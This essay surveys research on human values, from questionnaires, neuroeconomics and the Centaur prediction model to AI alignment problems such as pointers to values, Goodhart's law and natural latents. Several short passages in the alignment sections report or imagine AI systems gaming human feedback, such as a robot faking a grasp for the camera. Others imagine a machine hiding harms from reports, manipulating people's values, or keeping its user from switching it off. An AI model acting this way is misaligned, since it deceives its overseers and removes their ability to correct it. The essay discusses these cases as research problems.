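In 2003, Bardi and Schwartz compared people's value ratings with how often they did things that seemed to express each value, such as observing traditional customs on holidays or doing something unconventional. When people reported their own behaviour, the correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.7, depending on the value. The correlations were generally lower when a partner or an acquaintance reported the behaviour, probably because people who describe both their values and their behaviour tend to make the two agree. But they didn't disappear even then, so the ratings can't be only a matter of self-image.

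In a study Schwartz published in 1996, students decided how to divide money between themselves and a classmate. Those who rated benevolence highly were more likely to cooperate, with a correlation of just under 0.4, and those who rated power highly were less likely to, with a negative correlation of about the same size. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation between people. That is a lot for one decision about a small sum, but most of the variation comes from other things, such as what each student expected the classmate to do.

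In Bardi and Schwartz's study, the link to behaviour also varied by value. It was strongest for stimulation and tradition, followed by hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and it was weak for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure explains part of the difference. Most people will help a colleague carry a heavy box whether or not they put benevolence first, because refusing would look rude. There is no such pressure to go skydiving, so the people who go are mostly those who want the excitement.

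## Do the best models of human behaviour contain values?

Value questionnaires predict some of what people do, but other models might predict more without including values. If the most accurate model of the smoker had no part that represented anything he cares about, an eliminativist could fairly ask why we should believe in his values. Neuroscientists have searched the brain for such a part, and other researchers have trained large networks to predict people's choices.

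### A common scale in the brain

Choosing between a concert ticket and a good meal means comparing very different things. Many neuroeconomists, who study choice by combining economics with brain research, think the brain gives each option a number on a single scale, which they call a *common currency*. For a smoker, a cigarette's number is what it is worth to him tonight. His lasting concern for his health is separate, though it might affect his choices by lowering that number.

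Much of the evidence comes from brain scans of people who are considering things they might receive. In 2012, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher combined thirteen such studies and found that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low behind the forehead, rose with how much people wanted a reward, whatever kind it was. Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable combined 206 studies in 2013 and found the same pattern there and in the ventral striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. Some other regions, including the anterior insula, responded to both very good and very bad prospects, so their activity may reflect how much is at stake.

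Activity in the prefrontal area is also correlated with the trades people make. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which casts doubt on a common currency, describes a study in which activity in part of this area varied with the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces.

Researchers have also recorded from single neurons in monkeys. Suppose a monkey's choices show that it treats one drop of grape juice as equal to three drops of apple juice. Some neurons in its orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, will respond about equally to the two offers. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites experiments in which electrically stimulating this area changed monkeys' choices. But according to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, damaging the area or switching it off has had conflicting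 effects. One study in rats is titled *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*.

### Is it really value?

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv think the brain usually chooses without calculating such a number. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), they define value as an amount that belongs to an option whatever the alternatives are, so an orange should have the same value next to an apple as next to a cake. But in an experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Neurons would respond this way if they registered the result of a comparison, but values in a common currency are supposed to be the inputs to it.

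Many other things rise and fall with value, including attention and how vigorously an animal moves. Even neurons that only register which juice is on offer could seem to track value. Suppose each of these neurons responds to three juices at three unrelated rates. Those rates can fall in six orders. One matches the monkey's ranking of the juices and one reverses it, so a third of these neurons would appear to track value. In real recordings, some neurons fire faster as value rises and others fire more slowly, while most show no relationship.

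Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test. If neurons encode amounts of value, two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice together should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10. They knew of no one who had tried this. Even if the activity matched, researchers couldn't easily tell a neuron that encodes value from one that encodes preference, because they estimate an animal's values from its choices and have no independent measure of what the juice is worth to it.

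Chandra Sripada, a psychiatrist and philosopher, replied in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026). He concedes that people often use shortcuts, such as choosing the flat with the lowest rent, without working out a total value for each option. But he cites evidence that people learn which shortcuts work best in which situations, and thinks they use value to choose a shortcut.

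Sripada also argues that a common currency can produce inconsistent choices. Suppose an employer likes two candidates equally, Ann for her personality and Ben for his work ethic. His attention moves between the two qualities, and he picks whoever is ahead when he stops, so each candidate gets the job half the time. Then Amy, who is very like Ann, applies. Ben still wins half the time, but Ann and Amy now win a quarter each. Fixed values for Ann and Ben wouldn't explain why Ann used to win as often as Ben and now wins half as often, but the employer was adding up value on a single scale throughout. So the preference reversals that psychologists find don't rule out a common currency. But a single scale combined with shifting attention can fit many patterns of choice, which makes the scale harder to test.

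### Two buttons and no values

Hayden and Niv prefer the idea that animals learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. *Value-free reinforcement learning* (Bennett, Niv and Langdon, 2021) proposes this as a minimal model of how rewards shape behaviour.

Imagine a machine that presses one of two buttons. The left button gives 3 drops of juice and the right gives 1. The machine stores one number, *d*, and presses left with the probability that the cake formula gives when *d* replaces *bD*:

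*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)).

It also keeps a baseline of 2 drops, the average of the two payouts. After a left press that yields *r* drops, it adds (*r* − 2)(1 − *p*) to *d*. After a right press, it subtracts (*r* − 2)*p* from *d*.

At first *d* is 0, so the machine presses each button half the time. If it presses left, it gets 3 drops and adds 0.5 to *d*, which raises *p* to 0.62. If it then presses right, it gets only 1 drop. This is below the baseline, so *d* rises again, to 1.12, and *p* rises to 0.75. Eventually it will almost always press left, and anyone watching would say it was trying to get as much juice as possible.

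But *d* doesn't measure what either button is worth. If the buttons gave 30 and 28 drops and the baseline was 29, *d* would go through the same values. It doesn't measure the difference between the payouts either, since *d* keeps growing while the payouts stay the same. An economist who fitted the cake formula to the machine's presses would conclude that the machine liked the left button more every day.

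Hayden and Niv describe four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops. A learner of this kind may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to choose them. These tendencies do not show that the last two actions are equally good, or that 2 drops are better than 1.

Some evidence suggests that people and animals learn in this way. In an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won money more often and, separately, which of two others lost money less often. Later, they tended to choose the better of the losing options over the worse of the winning ones. This makes sense if they had learned "choose this one" and "avoid that one", but not if they had learned what each option was worth. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) found that a model that directly learned actions fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a matched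 model that learned values.

In *Habits Without Values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig modelled habits as growing through repetition alone. Each time someone repeats an action, its habit strength moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards 1. If the fraction is a tenth, smoking after dinner on twenty evenings raises the strength from 0 to about 0.88, whether or not the smoker enjoys it. But their full model also has a goal-directed system that uses values, and it competes with the habit system for control of behaviour.

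### Where the value went

The two-button machine still depends on *r*, which measures how good the result of each press was. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) argues that learners of this kind need value to learn, even if they don't use it when they act.

In the juice example, each press has only an immediate result. Suppose instead that the left button gives 1 drop and ends the game, while the right button gives nothing but opens a door to a button that gives 5. A machine that used only immediate rewards would learn to press left. To learn to press right, it has to credit that press with the 5 drops that came later. Computer scientists define an action's value as the total reward that follows it, usually with later rewards counting for less. The machine calculates this value, uses it to adjust its tendencies, and then discards it.

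Sripada makes the same argument and adds that the total has to combine different kinds of reward, such as food and safety, on one scale. Hayden and Niv had already accepted that reinforcement learning presupposes such a scale, but they denied that the brain routinely looks up the value of each option when it chooses. So both sides can accept that something like value shapes behaviour and still disagree about whether the brain keeps a record of it. Fox and Loewenstein note that the standard definition of value relies on doubtful assumptions about animals, for example that they discount the future at a constant rate.

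Psychologists can test whether an animal retains a record of a reward by changing what the reward is worth. Christopher Adams (1982) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then taught some of them to dislike the pellets by making them ill after eating them. When he gave the rats the lever again, without pellets, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less if they had earned 100 during training, but kept pressing if they had earned 500. A machine that stored only a tendency to press, or only a single value for the lever, would also keep pressing, because that number would have been set when the pellets were still good. The rats that pressed less must have known that the lever gave pellets and that they no longer wanted them.

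It seems hard to train people to behave like the second kind of rat. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which long training failed to make people ignore such changes. When the smoker's dentist retires, he finds another, which suggests that he too is tracking a result he wants. A model containing only tendencies would predict that he goes to the old address.

### Almost ten thousand pairs of gambles

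Predictive models offer another way to find out whether values are needed. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a study in *Science* in which people chose between gambles online, with almost 10,000 different pairs. Most classical theories give each gamble a value,

*V* = π(*p*₁)*u*(*x*₁) + π(*p*₂)*u*(*x*₂) + …,

where *u*(*x*) is how much the person likes a payout and π(*p*) is how much weight its probability gets. In expected utility theory, π(*p*) is just *p*. In prospect theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and feel losses more than gains.

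Peterson and colleagues let neural networks learn these functions from the data. They then relaxed the theory in stages, until a network could take both gambles as input together and predict the choice without giving either a separate value.

Separate values have consequences that researchers can check. Suppose the chance of choosing A over B depends only on *V*(A) − *V*(B), through the same formula as the machine's *p*. If 73% of people choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, both differences are 1, so the difference between A and C must be 2 and 88% should choose A over C. A network that takes both gambles as input together can predict any percentage for A over C.

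With enough data, the learned functions predicted choices better than the classical formulas, and networks that processed both gambles together did better still. So how much people seem to value a gamble depends on what else is on offer, as Tremblay and Schultz found for neurons. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that was nearly as accurate. It has two versions of *u* and two of π, weighted according to the pair of gambles. The best human-readable model therefore had more value functions than the classical theories.

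The results may partly reflect how the researchers collected the data. Tobias Thomas and colleagues (2024) found signs that the online participants chose more randomly than people in a laboratory, for example when one gamble was plainly better. The percentages also combine many people's answers. If half of them seek risk and half avoid it, the combined percentages can break the 88% rule even though each person has fixed values.

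### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, the most ambitious model of this kind. The researchers wrote out each participant's session from 160 psychology experiments as text, covering more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices, and trained the language model Llama 3.1 to predict the choices. They trained only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the model's original parameters.

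They tested it on people whose data it had not seen. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choices these people made, compared with 57% for existing psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric means, calculated from the published scores.) It beat the psychological models in all but one experiment. It also did well on a three-option task that was not in its training data. The rival model did very badly on that task, but its settings came from a task with two options.

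Centaur has no built-in variable for what a person wants, but one of its uses shows how hard it is to say whether a model contains values. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, listed from most to least reliable, had approved each product. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices. The explanation was that people pick the product with more approvals and follow the most reliable expert when there is a tie. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule, especially when people followed a more reliable expert against the majority. After examining those cases, the researchers replaced the rule with a weighted average of two shortcuts, counting approvals and following the most reliable expert, which matched Centaur's accuracy.

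They concluded that people combine shortcuts. But they had written each shortcut as a way of scoring the options. Counting approvals gives every expert a weight of 1, while following the best expert gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from best to worst. Suppose only the best expert approves of one kettle, and only the two worst approve of another. Counting gives the kettles scores of 1 and 2, and following the best expert gives them 1 and 0.375. A weighted average with three quarters of the weight on following the best expert gives them 1 and about 0.78, so the first kettle wins. We could call these averages the values of the kettles to the buyer. Whether the model contains values, at least in the neuroeconomists' sense, therefore depends on what we call its parts.

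### What Centaur's critics found

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubted that Centaur understood the tasks. They replaced the instructions with "Please choose option A" (Live Science, *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*). A person would choose A every time, but Centaur still tended to predict the answers people had given to the original questions. It had apparently learned patterns in the experiments that make answers predictable without the instructions. This matters for values because someone who understands a request can connect it to what he wants, and a model can't be using that connection if it doesn't use the request.

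Sabrina Namazova, Alessandra Brondetta and colleagues, in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), distinguished predicting a person's next choice from simulating a whole session. Centaur predicts a choice from everything the person has done so far, but it simulates a session from only its own earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues found that its simulated behaviour differed systematically from people's. Binz and colleagues had reported good simulations in three tasks, so how well Centaur simulates people may depend on the task.

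Others objected to treating accuracy as an explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether a model that matches people's behaviour must share their mechanisms. The objection is right, and it applies to eliminativists as well. Centaur may predict people's behaviour accurately without thinking as they do, so the absence of a labelled value in Centaur doesn't show that people have no values.

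### Looking inside a network

A network may also represent something that its makers never labelled. Researchers can look for a pattern of internal activity that tracks a quantity such as value, then strengthen or weaken the pattern and see whether the output changes. The second step matters because a pattern, like a neuron, can track value without affecting what the system does.

*The Value Axis* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind in the language model Qwen3-8B. The pattern tracks how well the model's current attempt at a task is likely to turn out, and altering it affects whether the model continues or tries something else. The paper acknowledges that the pattern could reasonably be defined in many ways. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) uses similar methods to trace how descriptions of pain and pleasure relate to a choice made by another model, Gemma-2-9B-it. Both papers study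 how a general language model makes its own choices, whereas Centaur was trained specifically to predict people. Binz and colleagues suggest examining Centaur's internal representations too.

Suppose a future version of Centaur correctly predicted that the smoker would replace his dentist, mend his seat belt and accept a lung scan. It might have learned these as unrelated facts about middle-aged men. But if researchers weakened one pattern inside the model and all three predictions changed, while his predicted taste in music stayed the same, that pattern would link the predictions in the way his friends think his concern for his health links the actions.

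A model with an explicit value can mislead us in the opposite way. Suppose a model of the smoker includes his concern for his health, his craving and a rule that he repeats what he did the day before, and it correctly predicts what he does on 98% of evenings. If we remove the concern and the model is still right 98% of the time, the other parts account for its success on ordinary evenings. His concern might matter only in the week after a bad scan, and to find out we would have to test the model on that week with and without the concern.

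### Feelings, words and self-image

Several writers have proposed mechanisms that do include values. These mechanisms are hypotheses about how the brain works, and none has been tested as thoroughly as the models of gambling.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) proposes that values are mental representations that carry feelings, and that these feelings encode what the brain has learned about how rewarding things are. The feelings vary with context, so the thought of a cigarette may be inviting after dinner and unpleasant in a doctor's waiting room. The proposal would explain how people can value things they have never tried. For example, a smoker who starts to think of vaping as a kind of smoking would come to have some of the same feelings about it. A difficulty is that motivation doesn't always match feelings. Kent Berridge's experiments show that rats can work harder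 or less hard for a reward without any change in how much they seem to like it, and many smokers say they crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy.

Beren Millidge gives language a larger role in *The Computational Anatomy of Human Values* (2023). He thinks values such as justice are mainly concepts that people learn from language and culture, and that become linked to the brain's more basic rewards. This would explain why people can argue about their values and pass them on in words, and why someone can sincerely praise honesty but lie when frightened. It would also mean that a dog can want things without having values in this sense.

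Steven Byrnes distinguishes what motivates people from what they call their values. In his account, the brain continually gives the current thought a score, which he calls *valence*. People keep thoughts with high valence in mind and act on them, and drop thoughts with low valence. This would explain the mixed feelings about drugs that he described to Wentworth and Lorell, since the drug and the idea of being a user can have opposite scores. Byrnes thinks people usually say "my values" about the desires they like to see in themselves, so the phrase describes their self-image more than everything that motivates them.

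On this view, the self-image still affects what people do, because thoughts about oneself have valence too. Tonight the smoker may think only about the cigarette, and light it. If his daughter rings first and asks whether he is still smoking, he may think about what kind of father he is and leave the packet in the drawer. A model that contained only his craving would correctly predict what he does on most evenings, but not on this one. But Byrnes's valence is a single scale, so he still has to answer Hayden and Niv's doubts about whether the brain has one.

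## What can a system that serves human values point at?

Suppose a machine could read every score the smoker's brain gives to his thoughts, and found that the thought of his daughter being happy scores very highly. To help him, it would still have to work out what counts as her being happy in the world outside his head. In AI research, a *pointer* to someone's values is a specification that picks out what he values, as opposed to his estimate or report of it. A pointer can fail even if his values are definite, because he values things as he pictures them, and the picture may be wrong.

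### The happiness of ghosts

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines a machine that shows people pictures of possible worlds and records which they prefer. In some of these worlds, there is a genocide in a distant country. People would rank those worlds low if they knew about it, but most of the pictures don't show it, and the ones that do are mostly news photographs. The machine may infer that people dislike seeing mass graves in the news, and aim for a world in which nobody reports the killing.

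A real machine has made a similar mistake. In an experiment that Steiner mentions in *Goodhart: Endgame*, people trained a robot to pick up a ball, using their own judgments of its attempts. The robot learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked to them like a successful grasp.

The machine could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those. But people can't foresee all the effects of an action, and some actions may not fit into their picture of the world, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a medieval farmer's. The machine would still be serving people's estimates of how things are, but they care about how things really are. Wentworth gives the example of someone who pays to have her name engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft leaving the solar system. She would mind if an engineer took the plaque off just before launch, although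 she would never find out.

The standard theory of choice already allows a person to value things he can't observe directly. It describes him as choosing the action *a* that maximizes E[*u*(*X*) | *a*], his expected utility given that action, where *u* is his utility function and *X* is all the variables in his model of the world. Most of these variables are latent. The smoker sees his daughter's face and hears her voice, and infers that she is happy. The theory uses an expected value because he doesn't know *u*(*X*) and may never know it.

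He doesn't need to calculate it either. If *u* is a sum *f*₁(*X*₁) + *f*₂(*X*₂) + … and his choice affects only *X*₃, he can just compare *f*₃(*X*₃) for each option. He can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about her. If nothing he does affects her, we can't tell from his choices how much he values her happiness.

Wentworth then asks what a machine should do for a man who values the happiness of ghosts. The man wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If the machine adopts his model of the world, it will make his mistakes, but if it uses a better model, that model will contain nothing his value could apply to. The *pointers problem*, as Wentworth calls it, is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Some variables plainly do correspond to something.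 Even an alien, for example, could notice that trees resemble one another and that examining one tells you about others. Wentworth thinks the conceptual difficulty is in the pointing rather than the valuing.

Wentworth took the name from the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, who had written several posts about "stable pointers to value". Peter de Blanc had described a closely related problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), in which an agent replaces its model of the world with a better one that doesn't contain the things its goal refers to. In Wentworth's version, a person has one model and a helper has another. Researchers still refer to his essay, for example in *A Test Suite for Concepts* and *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes*, both from the summer of 2026.

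### Depression without the concept

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) gives an example that is harder to dismiss than ghosts, which nobody has to look after because they don't exist. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes poor sleep, tiredness and low mood, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that keep one another going. For example, a man might sleep badly, be too tired to see his friends, and then lie awake feeling lonely.

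Suppose people couldn't grasp this and wanted a machine to get rid of depression. The machine's model might include every link between the symptoms but have no variable for depression. The machine would do a poor job if it switched to people's cruder model, and it shouldn't just persuade them that it had cured everyone.

Wentworth suggested treating the two models as languages and looking for the most faithful translation. Demski objects that even the best translation may be bad, and that the machine should then recognize this instead of acting on the translation. He proposes that the machine use models that people believe track the things they care about, even if they don't understand those models. Someone might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel Prize for her work on depression to judge how depressed he is, even when her judgement differs from his own. The aim is for the machine's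 estimates to match the truth, as far as that person can tell. If the aim were to match the person's own estimates, the machine could succeed by fooling him.

Wentworth replied that he had reached a similar view. An advantage of this standard is that it can apply even if depression isn't a single thing, as long as people have some idea of what a better judgment of it would be. But the standard is only as reliable as the experts people choose, and many people have trusted quacks.

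Demski also considers a case where the ghosts matter more. A man thinks he should be honest, work hard and protect his family because this pleases the ghosts of his ancestors. When he learns there are no ghosts, he could keep these values and drop the explanation. He could drop every value he had based on ghosts, which would leave him with pleasures such as food and dancing. Or he could try to work out which values he would have had anyway. He might not trust his first reaction, so a machine that predicted it correctly wouldn't necessarily have identified his values.

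One commenter doubted that many people are like this. Most of a person's concerns, such as protecting his family, don't depend on a belief in ghosts, even if he mentions ghosts when he explains them. Steiner pointed out that someone who lights incense for the ghosts may also be doing it to fit in with his neighbours, or because he likes the smell. The machine could reasonably keep buying him incense for either reason. This works for beliefs that play a small part in what a person cares about, but it doesn't help much if the doubtful idea is one he uses everywhere, such as the difference between being alive and being dead.

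### A map with a gap in it

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, formalized the problem in a review of *The Pointers Problem*. A person's ontology has a set of states, and a function *r* gives each state a value. A better model has its own states, and a map *i* takes each of these states *s* to a state in the person's ontology. The value of *s* to the person is therefore *r*(*i*(*s*)).

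For example, suppose the smoker's ontology has only two states, alive and dead, with values 1 and 0. In the machine's model, he can be awake, asleep, dead or suspended. "Suspended" means that doctors have cooled his body until his heart and brain stopped, but could still revive him. Surgeons already do this briefly during some operations on the aorta, but suppose the machine could do it for decades.

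| State in the machine's model | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | alive, 1 | alive, 1 |
| Asleep | alive, 1 | alive, 1 |
| Dead | dead, 0 | dead, 0 |
| Suspended | alive, 1 | dead, 0 |

A machine that could only book his medical appointments would do the same thing under either map, because it could never put him in the fourth state. The maps matter if the machine can also suspend him and is asked to maximize the chance that he is alive in fifty years. If his risk of dying is 1% a year in ordinary life and 0.1% a year in suspension, his chances of surviving that long are about 61% and 95% respectively. The machine should therefore freeze him tonight under the first map, but under the second map that would be as bad as killing him.

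Kosoy's version requires that whatever can happen next in the better model also be possible in the person's ontology, which can sometimes decide between maps. If the smoker is sure that the dead never come back, the second map fails, because a suspended man can wake up. If he is sure that everyone alive has a heartbeat, the first map fails. If he is sure of both, neither map works. If he is sure of neither, both maps work, and ten independent states that could each be mapped either way would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible maps.

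Kosoy mainly criticizes Wentworth for overlooking how people learn. People never commit to one complete model, so their values can't depend on one. In Kosoy's version, a person considers many models of the world, each with its own map to a single ontology loose enough to fit all of them. This explains how people could care about staying alive before they knew any biology. But the ontology never changes. The smoker might respond to suspension by giving up the idea that everybody is either alive or dead, and would then face de Blanc's crisis again.

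### Goodhart's law with no true values

A machine that freezes a man to keep him alive is an example of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes cases where people rely on a metric to improve something until improving the metric further is useless or harmful. Trainers, for instance, once rewarded dolphins for each piece of litter they brought from the pool, and the dolphins learned to tear the litter into smaller pieces.

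The usual explanation compares a proxy *U* with what people want, *V*. Suppose a restaurant's rating is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount. A restaurant rated 4 points above average will then typically be only 2 points better than average, because half of its lead comes from error. The higher the rating, the larger the gap. Other variants have different causes, but they also involve a *V* that the proxy fails to match.

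Steiner set out to write about machines that avoid Goodhart's law, but decided that this framing made no sense for human values because he thinks people have no *V*. He still thought the law described a real danger, so he needed another way to state it.

Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, describes the same kind of divergence in a case where there is no true quantity. Arm strength and grip strength are closely correlated, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Suppose the correlation is 0.8. The strongest arm among ten million people will be about 5.2 standard deviations above average. That person's grip will probably be about 0.8 × 5.2 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations above average, with only about a 4% chance of reaching 5.2. Neither is the true measure of strength, but "strong" is a useful word because the two go together in most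 people.

Alexander thinks "happiness" works the same way. It covers good moods, satisfaction with one's life and a sense that life has meaning, which usually go together. A machine that pursued just one of them as far as possible might fill the universe with blissful nervous tissue. This would be the best possible world according to one idea of happiness and worthless according to another. We couldn't tell which idea was right from our ordinary use of the word, because we learned it from cases where the two agree.

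Steiner generalizes this in *Goodhart: Endgame* with a version of Goodhart's law he calls Relative Goodhart. If a machine makes the world extremely good according to one model of what people want, the result will often be bad according to other reasonable models. He calls the version that uses true values Absolute Goodhart. He thinks replacing true values with models is useful because people can check one model against another, but can't check a machine's plan against true values that nobody has found.

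Whether one model of a person's values is the true one can also change what a machine should do. Steiner imagines a machine with ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them give a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000 out of 10. Suppose all ten give an ordinary meal a 7. If exactly one model were true, and each were equally likely to be it, the machine should compare the average scores, 101.8 and 7, and serve the strange meal. Steiner thinks no model is the true one, so he can have the machine give more weight to the pessimistic scores and serve the ordinary meal.

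This depends on being able to compare scores between models, which Steiner considers an unsolved problem. Much of the danger in this example comes from the scale of the tenth model's scores. If the machine first rescaled them so that the highest was 10, the strange meal would average only 2.8, and even someone who believed in true values would choose the ordinary one.

One reader also argued that Goodhart's law never required true values. He said people assume them to show that a proxy is dangerous even in the best case, and that if there are no true values, the problem can only get worse. That is a fair defence of the law as a warning, but a machine's designer also needs a way to tell when the machine has gone wrong. Steiner at least offers one, which is to look for plans that some reasonable models strongly reject.

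His advice is to keep the world within the range where these models agree. He doubts that some wonderful state lies far outside that range, because he expects that the idea of human preferences no longer applies there. A commenter objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want machines to invent new technologies. If the smoker's life will change whatever the machine does, the machine has no familiar option to choose.

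### Variables that survive a change of model

If the machine's model had to contain the things the smoker cares about, it wouldn't matter if the rest differed from his. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell describe conditions that guarantee this for some variables. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain them with different latent variables, and ask when one agent can be sure that his variables are functions of the other's.

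If someone tosses a bent coin 1,000 times and you know how often it tends to land heads, the first 500 tosses give you no further information about the last 500. You can also estimate that tendency from either half alone, and if it is 95%, the estimate will usually be within a percentage point or two. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable *natural* if it explains everything the parts have in common and can be estimated from any one of them.

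Suppose the smoker has a variable that he can recover from either half of the data, and the machine has a variable that fully explains why the halves are related. If the machine's variable didn't determine the smoker's, the first half would still carry information about the smoker's variable. That would also be information about the second half, since the second half reveals the smoker's variable too, so the machine's variable wouldn't fully explain how the halves are related. The machine's variable must therefore determine the smoker's. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately, and that no weaker conditions guarantee a translation without further assumptions.

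This is the most precise answer yet to Wentworth's question of what "correspond" means. It requires only that some of the things people value are natural in this sense. It also shows how a pointer could fail. For ordinary people, "alive" probably comes close to being natural in this sense, because a man's pulse, breathing and conversation each show whether he is alive. In a suspended man, these signs no longer go with the possibility that he will get up tomorrow, so the machine's model may not contain a variable that matches the smoker's idea of being alive.

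The main difficulty is that people care about many things that leave few traces. In 2020 Wentworth himself mentioned a smiling face that might be a grimace. Similarly, nobody can recover the name on the plaque from other parts of the spacecraft. A defender could say that only the general concepts, such as a name or a feeling, have to be natural, because people learn these from many examples. That seems right for names but is less clear for values such as dignity, which people apply to the same examples in different ways.

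The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions, but people want a machine's help partly because it predicts better than they do. Even if the machine's model contained everything in the smoker's model, the machine would still have to find out which of those things he valued.

### The models people would choose

Steiner's own proposal is that the machine should learn how people want it to model them, which doesn't require it to find anything that all good models share. Someone can describe a reluctant addict as wanting heroin or as not wanting it, and either description can fit everything he does. If the addict would reject the first description, the machine has a reason not to use it.

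Steiner's term *meta-preferences* covers these opinions about how to be modelled, as well as opinions about how to settle conflicts between preferences. He likes dancing and he likes the taste of sugar. In the first case he is thinking of his day as a series of activities, and in the second he is thinking of sensations that last a few seconds. A machine that counted only sensations might keep him at home eating sugar, and he finds it obvious that this would be the wrong way to combine the two. Similarly, if a machine settled every close moral question by choosing whatever produced more paperclips, people would object to the method even if they couldn't fault any single decision.

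This assumes that people have views about how they want to be understood and that a machine can learn them, but the machine needs some model of people to start with. Steiner admits that the proposal is self-referential and thinks this is acceptable. It might not be, because a machine learning the smoker's views would find that he approves of whichever model it started with. If it starts with the careful man who talks to his doctor, it will learn that he wants his cravings treated as interference, but if it starts with the man on the balcony, it may learn that he wants his doctor's nagging ignored.

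Steiner replies that the machine only has to end up within the range of values that people could reasonably ascribe to the smoker. For most questions that range is narrow. As one of Turchin's readers pointed out, almost nobody wants to be injured or to lose someone they love, and a machine that knew only this could prevent a great deal of harm. Under both of the smoker's self-models, the machine should put out a fire in his flat. The self-models conflict over cigarettes, and Steiner describes his proposal as a way of thinking about such cases, not a solution to them. He lists several unsolved problems, including how a machine could find models of people as agents within a larger model of the world, and how little it could know at the start and still learn that it should learn about humans.

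### A target the machine can move

A machine that serves people's values could also make its job easier by changing those values. Demski distinguishes this from ordinary *wireheading*, in which a machine seizes control of its own reward signal. He thinks designers can prevent the ordinary kind by having the machine judge its plans by their predicted effects on the world instead of by the reward it expects. But this doesn't stop the machine from manipulating people if it is trying to satisfy whatever they will want.

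One remedy is for the machine to serve the person as he is now, or was just before, so that it gains nothing by changing him. A machine that served the smoker this way would throw away his cigarettes at breakfast and buy more after dinner. Demski points out that such a machine would be no more inconsistent than the person it served. The alternative is to serve him as he was when he switched it on. If he switched it on at breakfast, the machine might lock the balcony door every evening, or stop him from switching it off.

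Demski also discusses an idea he attributes to Stuart Armstrong, that the machine should plan as though it couldn't influence people's values. But the machine would need to know which kinds of influence count as manipulation, and its plans might make no sense. Suppose Sally and Ben are in the same room and equally easy to persuade, and the machine must ignore its influence on Sally. It would then plan as though a speech would convince only Ben, when in fact it would convince both.

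### A utility function built from fragments

Armstrong's main proposal, in a 2019 research agenda, begins with small comparisons people make in their minds. The smoker pictures his daughter hearing him cough and thinks it would be better if she didn't. Armstrong calls this a *partial preference* because it ranks two situations but leaves nearly all their other details unspecified. A machine would collect many of these, weight them, adjust them to fit the person's meta-preferences and combine them into a utility function. He wants a utility function because he thinks a machine that maximizes one has no reason to change its goals, whereas other designs may be less stable.

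Armstrong assumes that people have enough partial preferences to produce an acceptable utility function, not that they already have one or that there is only one right way to construct it. Turchin objected that the result depends on the psychological theory behind the method. In Armstrong's theory, the mind contains conscious and unconscious models with preferences attached. A machine that used Freud's theory of the id, ego and superego would produce a different result. Both theories are internally consistent, so consistency can't show which result is good.

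For example, suppose the smoker's comparisons about health favour quitting with a total strength of 3, and his comparisons about pleasure favour smoking with a total strength of 2. If the machine counts them equally, he should quit. A Freudian might say that much of his concern for health is a parent's scolding that he has internalised, and count the health comparisons at half strength. Smoking then wins by 2 to 1.5.

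Armstrong agreed that different theories could lead to different results, but asked whether either result would be dramatically wrong. His method leaves many choices open, and he only wants the outcome to be all right. This is a good answer for the cigarettes, since a kind and sensible friend might help the man quit or leave him alone. It is less convincing for suspension, where a small change in weights could decide whether he spends fifty years frozen. Nobody has built such a system and compared the results of different theories, so we don't know how often they would differ this much.

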